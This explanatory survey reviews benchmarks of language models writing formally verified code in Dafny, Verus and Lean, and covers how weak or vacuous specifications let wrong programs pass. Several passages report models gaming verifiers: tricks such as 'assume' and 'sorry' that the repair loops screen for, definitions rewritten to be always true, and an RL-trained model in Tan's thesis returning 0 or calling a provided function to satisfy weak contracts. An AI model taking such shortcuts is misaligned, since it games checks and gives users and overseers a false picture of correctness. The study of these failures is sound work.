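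These systems were built around a particular method of checking, and just telling an agent to use such a method seems to do much less. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, danluu asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to implement the Zstd compression format in Rust under 26 different instructions. Some named a testing method, such as fuzzing or property-based testing, and others a verification tool, such as Lean or Verus. One condition added no instruction. Each condition had 80 runs at each of two effort levels, and a run succeeded if the program passed every hidden test.

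No instruction did much better than the rest, and giving no extra instruction did well above average. At the higher effort level, fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better than formal methods. The agents' work explains the result. When they used verification tools, they mostly proved irrelevant properties. Their property-based tests often used completely random data, which the program rejected before reaching the interesting code. One agent tested a feature that handles four data streams by giving it four identical streams, so the test couldn't detect whether the program had mixed them up.

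### Does stating the rule help?

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested this more directly. A logic bug is a violation of a rule that a program is supposed to follow, and such bugs are hard to find automatically because the program usually keeps running. The researchers compared four methods, all using the model Claude Mythos 5:

- *Code review:* an agent reads the source code and investigates anything suspicious.
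- *Informal proof:* the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code is correct, and a gap in the argument points to a possible bug.
- *Fuzzing:* the model helps a fuzzer search for inputs that expose a bug.
- *Symbolic execution:* an engine runs the program on symbols instead of particular values and uses a solver to work out which inputs lead to a violation.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the benchmark contained 21 known bugs from four established open-source projects, including the database SQLite. The model received the faulty source code but not the fix. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and it got credit if any of them made the faulty and corrected versions behave differently. The researchers ran each method three times on each bug. In one set of trials the model had to work out the violated invariant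 itself, and in the other the researchers told it the invariant.

| Method | Bugs found, invariant not stated | Bugs found, invariant stated |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

All four methods did better in the set of trials where they used stated invariants. The informal proofs improved most, from finding 8 of the 21 bugs to finding all of them. None of the methods produced a machine-checkable proof, so the experiment is not direct evidence about verifiers such as Dafny. The results do suggest that Mythos 5 could usually find a violation once it knew the invariant, and that working out the invariant was harder.

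A team would probably get a smaller improvement from its own contracts. The researchers knew which rule each bug broke and gave the model only that rule. Someone who writes contracts in advance has to guess which rules will matter, and the model has to check every rule they write. The scoring also ignored false alarms, so a run could include hundreds of useless inputs and still succeed.

Newer models are better at inferring the rules. In code review without stated invariants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these results could come from memory, because the bugs had been public for up to ten years. Mythos 5.2 still found fewer bugs without the invariants than the older Mythos 5 found with them.

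## How often can language models write code that a verifier accepts?

A model's success rate depends mostly on how much it has to write. When people supply a short program and its specification, the newest models can prove the program correct almost every time. Models do worse when they must also write the specification. In an August 2026 test on whole software repositories, the best agent finished 27 of 43.

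### Three tasks with very different scores

A verified program has three parts: the specification, the code that runs, and the proof, which in Dafny and Verus consists mostly of invariants and assertions. Tests of language models differ in which parts the model receives. For the array-maximum method, the three usual tasks would be:

- *Proof only.* The model receives the contract and the loop, and adds the invariants.
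- *Code and proof.* The model receives only the contract, and writes the loop and the invariants. This is vericoding.
- *Everything.* The model receives a sentence such as "return the largest number in an array", and writes the contract, the loop and the invariants.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, scored the parts separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, with Verus as the verifier. The strongest of the ten models they tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had one attempt at each problem:

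| What GPT-5.5 had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, from a description in English | 97.5% |
| Specification, from a description in English | 57.2% |
| Proof, for given code and a given specification | 13.8% |
| All three, from a description in English | 6.8% |

A model that almost always wrote correct code failed at about six out of seven proofs. A score on one of these tasks is therefore a poor guide to scores on the others.

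### Propose, check, repair

The number of attempts matters almost as much as the task. Most systems give the model several, and show it the verifier's errors in between. The loop that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used is typical:

1. The model receives a file with gaps where the code and proof belong, and fills them in.
2. A script searches the model's text for tricks that bypass the verifier, such as `assume` and `sorry`. It then inserts the text into the original file, so the model can't change the specification.
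3. The verifier checks the completed file. If it accepts the file and the script found no tricks, the task counts as solved.
4. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the model up to 20 attempts. On each retry, the model receives its full previous attempt and notes from another model call on the lessons of earlier ones. A reviewing model also looks for tricks that the automatic checks miss, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true.

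The first few repairs usually help most. DafnyBench is a collection of 782 verified Dafny programs with their invariants and assertions removed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro restored enough of them to satisfy Dafny for 68.5 percent of the programs in one attempt. With AxDafny, it reached 92.7 percent over repeated attempts, and most of the gain came within the first five. When the model also had to write the code, later attempts continued to help.

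*SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.5 on 178 small tasks described in English. Dafny accepted 71.3 percent of the programs on the first attempt, 83.1 percent by the second and 91.6 percent by the fifth. The last two attempts together added only five programs.

Weaker models gain less from repeated repair. In AlgoVeri, a benchmark of textbook algorithms, Zhao and colleagues gave models up to 15 rounds of repair. The success rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash in Dafny nearly tripled. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, stopped improving after about the third round. With the same total number of attempts, it did about as well by starting afresh each time as by using error messages to repair its last attempt.

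Training can also use the errors a verifier reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. A yes or no from the verifier is a poor reward for hard tasks, because if every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave partial credit based on the share of the required formulas that the verifier could prove. It also penalised any attempt that altered the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove, since a model could otherwise earn rewards that way.

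Training raised the success rate of open Qwen models from 66.1 percent to 93.5 percent on DafnyBench programs that had been held back from training, with both the code and the proof removed. The same training with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0 percent.

### The September 2025 baseline

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications, the largest set of vericoding tasks so far, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They dropped the tasks that failed quality checks, set aside a large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications, and ran nine models on the rest.

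| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the main test | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of the nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |

People usually quote the bottom row, which counts a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. Someone using a single model would have matched the middle row at best.

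The study also reports that success at pure verification in Dafny (the proof-only task on DafnyBench) rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. This well-known comparison has the same problem. Claude 3 Opus alone scored 68 percent in June 2024, while the 96 percent combines several models. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89 percent, which is still a large improvement for a year.

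The models had little trouble writing the code itself, and most of the difficulty was in the proofs. For one group of problems, the researchers also gave the models a description in English, which made no significant difference. Longer solutions were more likely to be wrong.

The table can't be used to rank the three languages because each was tested on a different set of problems. About a quarter of the Lean tasks, for example, relied on a new Lean feature for Hoare triples, and all nine models together solved only 7.6 percent of those. The researchers also used models to translate many specifications from one language to another, and some of the translations changed the meaning.

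### The same problems in three languages

AlgoVeri (Zhao et al., February 2026) removes this difficulty. Experts wrote matching contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean for its 77 textbook algorithms.

The problems are also harder than most in the 2025 set. They include insertion into a red–black tree, a search tree that colours its nodes red or black to stay balanced. Every path from top to bottom must contain the same number of black nodes. An insertion changes only a few nodes, but the proof has to show that this rule still holds for the whole tree.

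| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 30.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 13.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

These figures count a program only if the verifier accepted it and a second model judged that it used the requested algorithm. Without that judgment, Gemini's score in Dafny would have been 55.8 percent. The second model rejected some programs that bypassed the proof and others that used a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

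So Dafny was easier for these models, and differences between the problems don't fully explain the gap. It is less clear whether Verus or Lean was harder, because Gemini did much better in Verus while GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in both.

Gemini's errors may explain why its results differed between the three languages. In Dafny, it fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the proof. In Verus, where a program has to follow Rust's strict rules as well as the verifier's own, such errors kept appearing through all 15 rounds. In Lean, Gemini often cited theorems that don't exist or misapplied real ones. Lean may also have been at some disadvantage because the experts kept the contracts alike in all three languages instead of writing them in the style that suits Lean.

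### Verified programs that are too slow

Breen and colleagues tested AxDafny on 250 programming-contest problems they had translated into Dafny. The model received a description and a specification, and had to write the code and the proof. The researchers then compiled the verified programs for the easy and medium problems to Python and ran the contest's original tests, which limit time and memory.

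| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Verified by GPT-5.5 in one attempt | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| Verified by AxDafny | 75 | 52 | 14 |
| – passed the original tests | 32 | 6 | not reported |
| – ran out of time | 39 | 44 | not reported |
| – ran out of memory | 4 | 2 | not reported |

Repair raised the overall success rate from 11.6 to 56.4 percent. AxDafny verified programs for 52 medium problems, but only 6 of those programs passed the tests. Another 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. No verified program failed by returning a wrong answer.

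The specifications explain part of this, because they set requirements for the answer but not for the running time. Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The simplest program to verify tries every possible start and end, which is more or less what the specification describes. A list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion such pairs. A well-known faster method reads the list once, but its proof needs an extra invariant about the best sum that ends at the current position. Both programs meet the contract, so the slow one is the easier choice for a model that only has to satisfy the verifier.

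The translation to Python also contributed to the timeouts. Dafny's sets and maps run slowly in Python, and Breen and colleagues could only partly correct for this. They don't say how many programs would have finished in time in a faster language, so we can't tell how many of the 44 timeouts were due to bad algorithms. Still, a team that uses verified code from a model should keep its performance tests.

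### When the model also writes the specification

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems in Lean, tests models on writing both specifications and verified programs. For each problem, the model writes a specification from an English description, then proves it equivalent to a reference specification that it hadn't seen while writing its own. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, no system completed all of these steps for more than one problem.

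In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on CLEVER. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 completed up to 59 problems, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 56, and an agent with the open model Kimi K2.5 completed 35. The original evaluation used older models, different tools and a limit of ten minutes per problem, so better models explain only part of the gain.

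The researchers then examined the failures and found that errors in the benchmark caused many of them. The reference specification was wrong for 80 of the 161 problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 21 cases the reference reflected a misreading of the description, and in 15 it had "P and Q" in place of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might need to require that *if* a list has any elements, the result is the largest of them. With "and", it also requires the list to have elements, so no program can satisfy it for an empty list. Another 13 problems had descriptions with more than one reasonable reading, and the agents chose a different reading from the one in the reference.

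Sosso and colleagues also let each agent prove its program against its own specification, and counted the result if the specification was a reasonable reading of the description. Claude Code succeeded on 151 of the 157 possible problems, or 96 percent, compared with 90 percent for GPT-5.4 and 75 percent for Kimi K2.5. The agents themselves judged which specifications were reasonable, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. Claude Code's score on this benchmark is therefore 37 percent or 96 percent, depending on how one judges its specifications.

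Two other tests suggest that 96 percent is too optimistic for harder material. In *VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, agents had to translate 452 Python programs into Lean and to state and prove theorems about them. The programs ranged from simple exercises to tasks modelled on cryptography, aerospace and medical devices. Codex scored 0.42, Claude Code 0.36 and Leanstral-v2 0.23. Each score is an average over several factors, calculated so that a low value on one factor pulls the whole score down, and so is not the share of tasks solved.

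The agents scored lowest on choosing which theorems to state. On a scale from 0 to 1, no agent scored above 0.11 for how well its theorems covered those in the reference solution. The agents could often prove the theorems they stated, but they left out most of the ones that mattered. Repair raised the overall score by 14.3 percent but did not close this gap.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) uses 400 problems spread over C, Java, Rust and Python, with a different verifier for each language. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a specification and then a program to match. The verifiers accepted 356 of the programs (89 percent), but only 248 (62 percent) also had a specification that covered every requirement in the problem, so the verifiers' verdicts alone would overstate the success rate.

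### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many functions that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 real repositories, 30 originally in Python and 13 in Dafny, Verus or Rocq. The Lean translations of these repositories contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. An agent has 90 minutes per repository and gets credit only if it proves every specification. In one mode it receives the code and writes the proofs, and in the other it writes both.

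| Agent | Repositories completed, code and proof | Repositories completed, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Ten of the 43 repositories were not completed by any agent in either mode. Yet the best agent proved 87 percent of the specifications when it wrote both code and proof. A repository has 63 specifications on average. If each had an independent 87 percent chance of success, the agent would complete an average repository about once in 5,000 tries. It completed 27 of the 43, so its failures were concentrated in the other 16, nine of which had more than ten specifications left to prove.

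The specifications that remain unproved in a repository tend to depend on the same few missing invariants, so more attempts at each specification separately don't help. The agent has to find the shared fact, prove it as a lemma and build on it. In completed repositories, supporting lemmas made up more than 70 percent of the proof text, and at least one lemma almost always supported several specifications. Ye and colleagues also measured how many layers of lemmas each specification needed in one agent's finished proofs. The other runs that wrote both code and proof succeeded 84 percent of the time on specifications that needed no lemmas, and 51 percent of the time on those that needed four or more layers.

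Writing the code as well as the proof didn't always make the task harder. In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one of its own. It then proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code. The new code was correct but less efficient, like AxDafny's slow programs. In 17 other cases, an agent finished a repository when it was given the code but failed when it had to write the code itself.

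Some scores might rise with more time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when the 90-minute limit ran out. GPT-5.5 at very high effort had completed 25 of its 27 repositories after 45 minutes, so a longer limit would probably have helped it less.

### Models released since September 2026

Newer models have nearly solved the proof-only task for short programs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) returned to the contest problems, of which GPT-5.5 had proved 13.8 percent. A tool from their company, Asymptotic, translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs. It proved all 1,325 theorems, covering all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792.

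One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program repeatedly moves the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`. For 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Opus 5.5 found the invariant that the proof needs, which is that moving the remaining digits of `cur` onto `res` in the same way always gives the final answer. It finished the proof in about two minutes, with roughly 150 lines of Lean.

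Different test conditions explain part of the jump from 13.8 to 100 percent. GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no tools. Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times, though it never needed more than seven, and could run Lean without limit between submissions. For a fairer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Even on these problems, its first-attempt rate of 36 percent was well above GPT-5.5's 13.8 percent on the whole set. Opus 5.5 may have seen some of the Verus proofs in training, because they had been public since May, but nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems.

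The gap between languages in AlgoVeri may also be closing. Most models scored lowest in Lean on that benchmark, but Opus 5.5 had no difficulty with Lean on these problems.

Cheaper models can do much of this work. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each proved all ten at every effort setting. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, proved all ten at medium effort for about 50 cents each. Its predecessor, Claude Haiku 4.5, proved nothing in 43 attempts. In another run, the cheap model GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem in the benchmark first, and Opus 5.5 then tried the 179 that Luna had failed to prove. Together they proved every theorem for a recorded cost of $643.

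Contest problems are short, and experts had already written their specifications. Asymptotic doesn't yet know how well the result will carry over to its customers' code, where someone still has to write the specifications.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives some evidence from larger projects, using 100 theorems from 11 real Lean repositories on subjects such as compilers and circuits. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 proved 99 or 100 of them, depending on the effort setting, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol proved 93 to 97. An earlier test with Gemini 3 Pro had reached 65. This task is easier than Vero because the agent proves one theorem at a time in a repository where the surrounding definitions already exist.

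Lwin also used GPT-6 Astra on two connected developments. One proves, among other things, that every computation in the calculus of constructions eventually stops. The calculus is a small formal language related to the logic of Rocq and Lean. The finished proof has 233 files and about 28,600 lines, and it passed an independent checker. However, a person restarted the work after technical failures and gave the model strategic advice.

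## Can verified code still be wrong?

Verified code can still be wrong because a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification is missing, weak or mistaken, even a verifier that works correctly can accept a wrong program. Faults in the verifier or compiler can also let a wrong program through.

### How a wrong program passes

The contract for the array maximum has two conditions: no element exceeds the result, and the result is itself an element. If the author leaves out the second, 6 and 1,000,000 also satisfy the contract for the array [3, 5], whose maximum is 5. If the elements are signed 32-bit integers, a function that always returns 2,147,483,647 satisfies it for every array, because no such integer is larger. That function is easier to verify than the correct one because it needs no loop or invariants.

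The pump function has a stronger contract, but the program around it can still be wrong. Suppose a verifier has proved that the function delivers the ordered dose for every permitted input, but the calling code passes the 70 kg patient's ideal weight, 60 kg, instead of the actual weight. The unit check and the contract still pass, but the patient gets 14 percent less of the drug than the doctor ordered. Separate unit types for the two weights would catch this mistake, but only if someone had anticipated it.

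Nor does a proof expose an error that the function and its contract share, such as a missing factor of 1,000.

If a specification contains an impossible assumption, anything can be proved from it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model a deliberately false step to translate into Lean: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the theorem covers no cases, and Lean accepts a proof of it. Similarly, a function whose precondition can never be met can pass verification whatever its code does. Trying to verify code that calls the function would expose the problem, because the precondition could never be proved, but calls from unverified code would not reveal it.

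### "Verified but Vacuous"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a verifier's approval means less than it seems to. They put verified programs through three tests:

- *Accepted.* The verifier reports no errors.
- *Tied to a named specification.* At least one postcondition refers to a condition defined in a separate specification file.
- *Faithful.* The specification captures what the user asked for.

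The second test reads only the program's text and takes less than a hundredth of a second. It is meant to catch cases where, for example, the specification file defines `MaxCorrect`, which states what it means to be the maximum, but the method's contract never mentions it. Dafny then has nothing to prove about the result. A program can pass this test and fail the third. If `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result is zero or more, a method that returns 0 for the array [5, 3, 7] will verify.

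The researchers first reproduced another group's pipeline, in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of short programming tasks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
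| Accepted programs tied to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About 95 percent of the accepted HumanEval programs had no specification of what their results should be. Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and never read outside an array, but not that they compute the right answer.

The prompt, which came from the original pipeline, probably explains much of this because it didn't request postconditions and its worked example has none. The example instead lists expected results for particular inputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only at run time. The 1.9 percent figure therefore shows what can happen when nobody requests a specification, and does not measure what Opus 4.7 can write. The second test is also crude. It rejects a useful postcondition written directly into the contract, such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, because it names nothing in the specification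 file, but accepts a named condition that is always true.

Code without a postcondition can still be correct. Of the HumanEval programs without one, 94 percent passed the benchmark's tests, compared with 80 percent of the 86 programs that had one. The model may have written postconditions more often for harder problems, so the difference doesn't show that writing them makes the code worse.

The second experiment used the researchers' own pipeline, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the second test. They ran it on two sets of Rust problems and counted a program as fully verified only if every component had a proof.

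| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified, but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

These failures could come from bad specifications or from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the software that runs the tests, or the tests themselves. The study doesn't report how much each contributed, but a further check suggests that bad specifications were common. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and passed the tests, only 535 (41 percent) had preconditions and postconditions that passed the benchmark's own checks. The other 781 were verified against specifications that differed from the intended ones.

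Emergence AI's *VCG*, the company's own account of the pipeline, reports that on most of its Python benchmarks, VCG's programs passed the tests 14 to 16 percentage points less often than code the same model wrote from a single prompt. The company attributes the gap mainly to specifications that don't match the requirements. It adds that some of the single-prompt code may be solutions the model remembered from training.

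### Specifications written from faulty code

A model that sees the code while writing the specification may copy the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. Each model received the problem description and a program, but was not told whether the program was correct. It then wrote a specification for a verifier to check.

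A good specification should make verification fail when the program is incorrect, but the models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak to expose the bug or that described what the faulty code did. Having the model work out the contract from the description alone, before it saw the code, didn't fully solve the problem. The formal specifications were also worse at separating correct programs from incorrect ones than HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons about the program step by step in ordinary English.

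### Weak specifications in training

Training can teach a model to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks. The model earned full reward for a program that verified and partial reward for one that only compiled. On held-out tasks, its average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent of the maximum.

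Tan then read the model's answers to five of those tasks. One was a puzzle about packing cowbells. Its contract required only that the result be zero or more, and the model returned 0. Another was to calculate the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called that function.

Returning 0 doesn't solve the puzzle. Calling the ready-made function gives the right area, so a user might not mind, but it teaches the model little about writing programs. In both cases the model left the specification alone and used no command that skips a proof, so a search for altered specifications or skipped proofs would have missed both shortcuts. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from these shortcuts, and partial reward for programs that compiled also contributed.

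For the next run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks on difficulty, on how well the specification matched the description, and on how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed. On them, the average reward peaked at 24.7 percent and ended at 9.7 percent. The first run had ended at 53.9 percent, probably in large part because of easy or flawed tasks, although the two runs also used tasks from different collections.

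A third run ended with 31.1 percent of held-out tasks verified, up from 9.7 percent in an earlier run. Filtering does not explain the rise, because both runs used the filtered tasks. The third run used a 30-billion-parameter model, a different reward, and up to four attempts per task, with Dafny's error messages provided between attempts. The extra attempts seem to have added little, since 87 of the 90 successful solutions in the validation logs verified on the first attempt.

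### Running the specification on right and wrong answers

The most direct way to test a postcondition is to turn it into a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The program should accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. For the 70 kg patient's order, the pump's postcondition should accept 13.125 mL/h and reject 0.219, 13,125 and 10.

Xie and colleagues used this method to check the specifications in VeriContest. They collected wrong outputs by asking a model for five subtly broken versions of each correct program, by making small mechanical edits to the code, and by altering correct outputs directly. The median problem had about 270 correct outputs and 2,610 wrong ones.

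In one problem, a program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8 because it didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least zero.

The researchers' tool could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and found 60 that accepted wrong outputs. Reviewers read the other 152 and found 13 more. Including errors that people found at other stages, the team corrected 132 specifications, or 13 percent of the benchmark.

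*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to specifications that models write. It used 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces, with the site's official tests and its "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, the other leading models on 51 to 58 percent, and open models on 21 to 26 percent.

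The researchers illustrate the errors with the problem of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. A weak postcondition requires only that the number appears at the returned position. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it accepts position 3, although the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. The hacks exposed errors that the official tests had missed. Success rates also fell as the number of tests grew, so testing with only a few examples can make a specification look better than it is. Asking another model to judge the specifications was less reliable than running the tests, since the model missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests caught.

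The method also helps when someone translates a specification from one language to another. Before proving the VeriContest programs in Lean, Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate all 1,007 specifications. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of them. For most of the rest, the researchers relied on review, partly by sampling, and found no errors.

Running a postcondition has two main limits. As with run-time contracts, it doesn't work for conditions about every possible whole number, and such conditions are more common in hard problems. In VeriContest, the tool failed to convert 5 percent of postconditions for easy LeetCode problems and 18 percent for hard ones. The method also needs answers known to be right. Contest problems come with such answers, but a team writing new software may have only the examples in its requirements.

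### Checking that only one answer fits

A verifier can also check for weak postconditions without test cases. An ordinary proof shows that the code's result satisfies the postcondition. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof in the other direction, that any result satisfying the postcondition must equal the code's result.

Their example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, but whose postcondition requires only that the result be at least *a*. The verifier takes an arbitrary value that satisfies the postcondition and tries to prove that it equals the function's result. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, the value could be 4, but the function returns 5, so the proof fails. The failure reveals that the postcondition is missing a requirement about *b*.

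Zeng and colleagues tried this on three earlier collections of Dafny programs. Both proofs succeeded for 76 percent of the programs in DafnySynthesis, 61 percent in CloverBench and 43 percent in DafnyBench. The remaining specifications may not all be weak, because the verifier can fail to find a proof that exists. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes the same point about equivalence proofs in general and recommends test cases as a practical compromise.

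The check is also too strict for tasks with several right answers. If a user wants any position where a number occurs, a good postcondition accepts every such position, but the code returns only one.

Even when both proofs succeed, the code and the specification may share an error. For example, a pump function that omits the factor of 1,000 would pass if its postcondition omitted it too. Similar errors occurred when models wrote both the code and the specification for newly composed problems. The best model, GPT-5, produced matching pairs for only 2.65 percent of the problems in up to four attempts, and many of those pairs solved a simpler problem than the one described.

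### Comparing code, comments and specification

If the code and the specification can share a mistake, a description in English gives a third point of comparison. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares each pair of the three in both directions, which makes six checks. The verifier does one by proving that the code meets the specification. For each of the other five, a model reconstructs one part using only one of the others, and the system compares the reconstruction with the original.

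In one check, the model writes a contract for the array maximum from the comment "returns the maximum value *m* present in the array *a*". Dafny then tries to prove that the new contract is equivalent to the original. This proof would fail if the original did not require the result to be an element of the array.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover with GPT-4 on 60 textbook programs. Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct versions (87 percent) when each check had ten tries. It rejected all 240 versions with deliberate errors, all of which passed Dafny's verifier. On an existing collection, it rejected 9 of the 33 programs it could handle, and 6 of those 9 were wrong.

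The checks differed greatly in strength. When the researchers weakened only the contract, reconstructing the contract from the comment exposed all 60 cases. Reconstructing the code from the weakened contract exposed only 16, perhaps because GPT-4 guessed what the author had meant. GPT-4 also often overlooked missing details when it compared two English descriptions.

These were single functions with precise comments and exactly one right answer for each input. Clover also can't detect a mistake shared by the comment, the contract and the code, such as treating "weight" as ideal weight, because the three are still consistent with each other.

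### Planting bugs

One way to test whether a specification catches errors is to add a bug to the code on purpose and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification permits that bug. For the array maximum, the bug could be starting the running value at 0, as Shah and colleagues' function does. The full contract rules this out, but a contract without the second promise allows it.

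*Spec-Harness* (2026) shows that the scores can be hard to interpret. Its example is a Java method that switches a letter between upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a contract for it that covers only lower-case letters and requires only that the result be a capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" is allowed. The precondition also excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The verifier accepts this contract, and it also accepts `ensures true`, a postcondition that any result satisfies.

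On a scale from 0 to 1, the planted-bug score was 0.36 for the model's contract and 0.94 for an exact one. The empty contract scored 0.09 because one planted bug made verification fail for a reason unrelated to the contract. The score ranks the three contracts correctly, but it doesn't show that the model's postcondition is too weak and its precondition too strict. It also can't be calculated if the original code fails verification, which happens when someone revises the contract incorrectly.

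Loops add a complication. A planted bug may break an invariant, so the proof fails even though the contract itself would allow the bug.

### Human review

None of these methods can establish what the user wanted, so a person still has to read the specification, and people miss errors too. Zeng and colleagues report that 14 of 50 expert-written Dafny examples, which other researchers had treated as correct, had a flawed specification or program. In CLEVER, the reference specification was wrong for about half the problems.

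VeriContest gives some idea of what careful review involves. At least two experts independently read each problem and recorded a verdict with reasons, and a third compared the verdicts. This took about seven minutes per problem. For the 152 postconditions that the tool couldn't run, the first two reviewers agreed 86 percent of the time. They discussed the 21 postconditions they disagreed on and found that 10 were incomplete.

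One of the disputed cases was a puzzle about making burgers that use up exactly the available tomato and cheese slices. The specification said that *if* the program returns two numbers, a solution exists. It didn't require the program to return two numbers whenever a solution exists, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. This mistake is easy to miss in logical formulas. Zeng and colleagues suggest having a model translate the specification back into English for the user to confirm. A second model judged 83 percent of such translations accurate, so a reviewer would still need to look at the formulas.

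### Has the bottleneck moved?

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that the hard part of verification is now deciding what to prove and describing the software accurately, rather than finding proofs. They were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of Anthropic's software kits, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run can't establish that the software is now correct.

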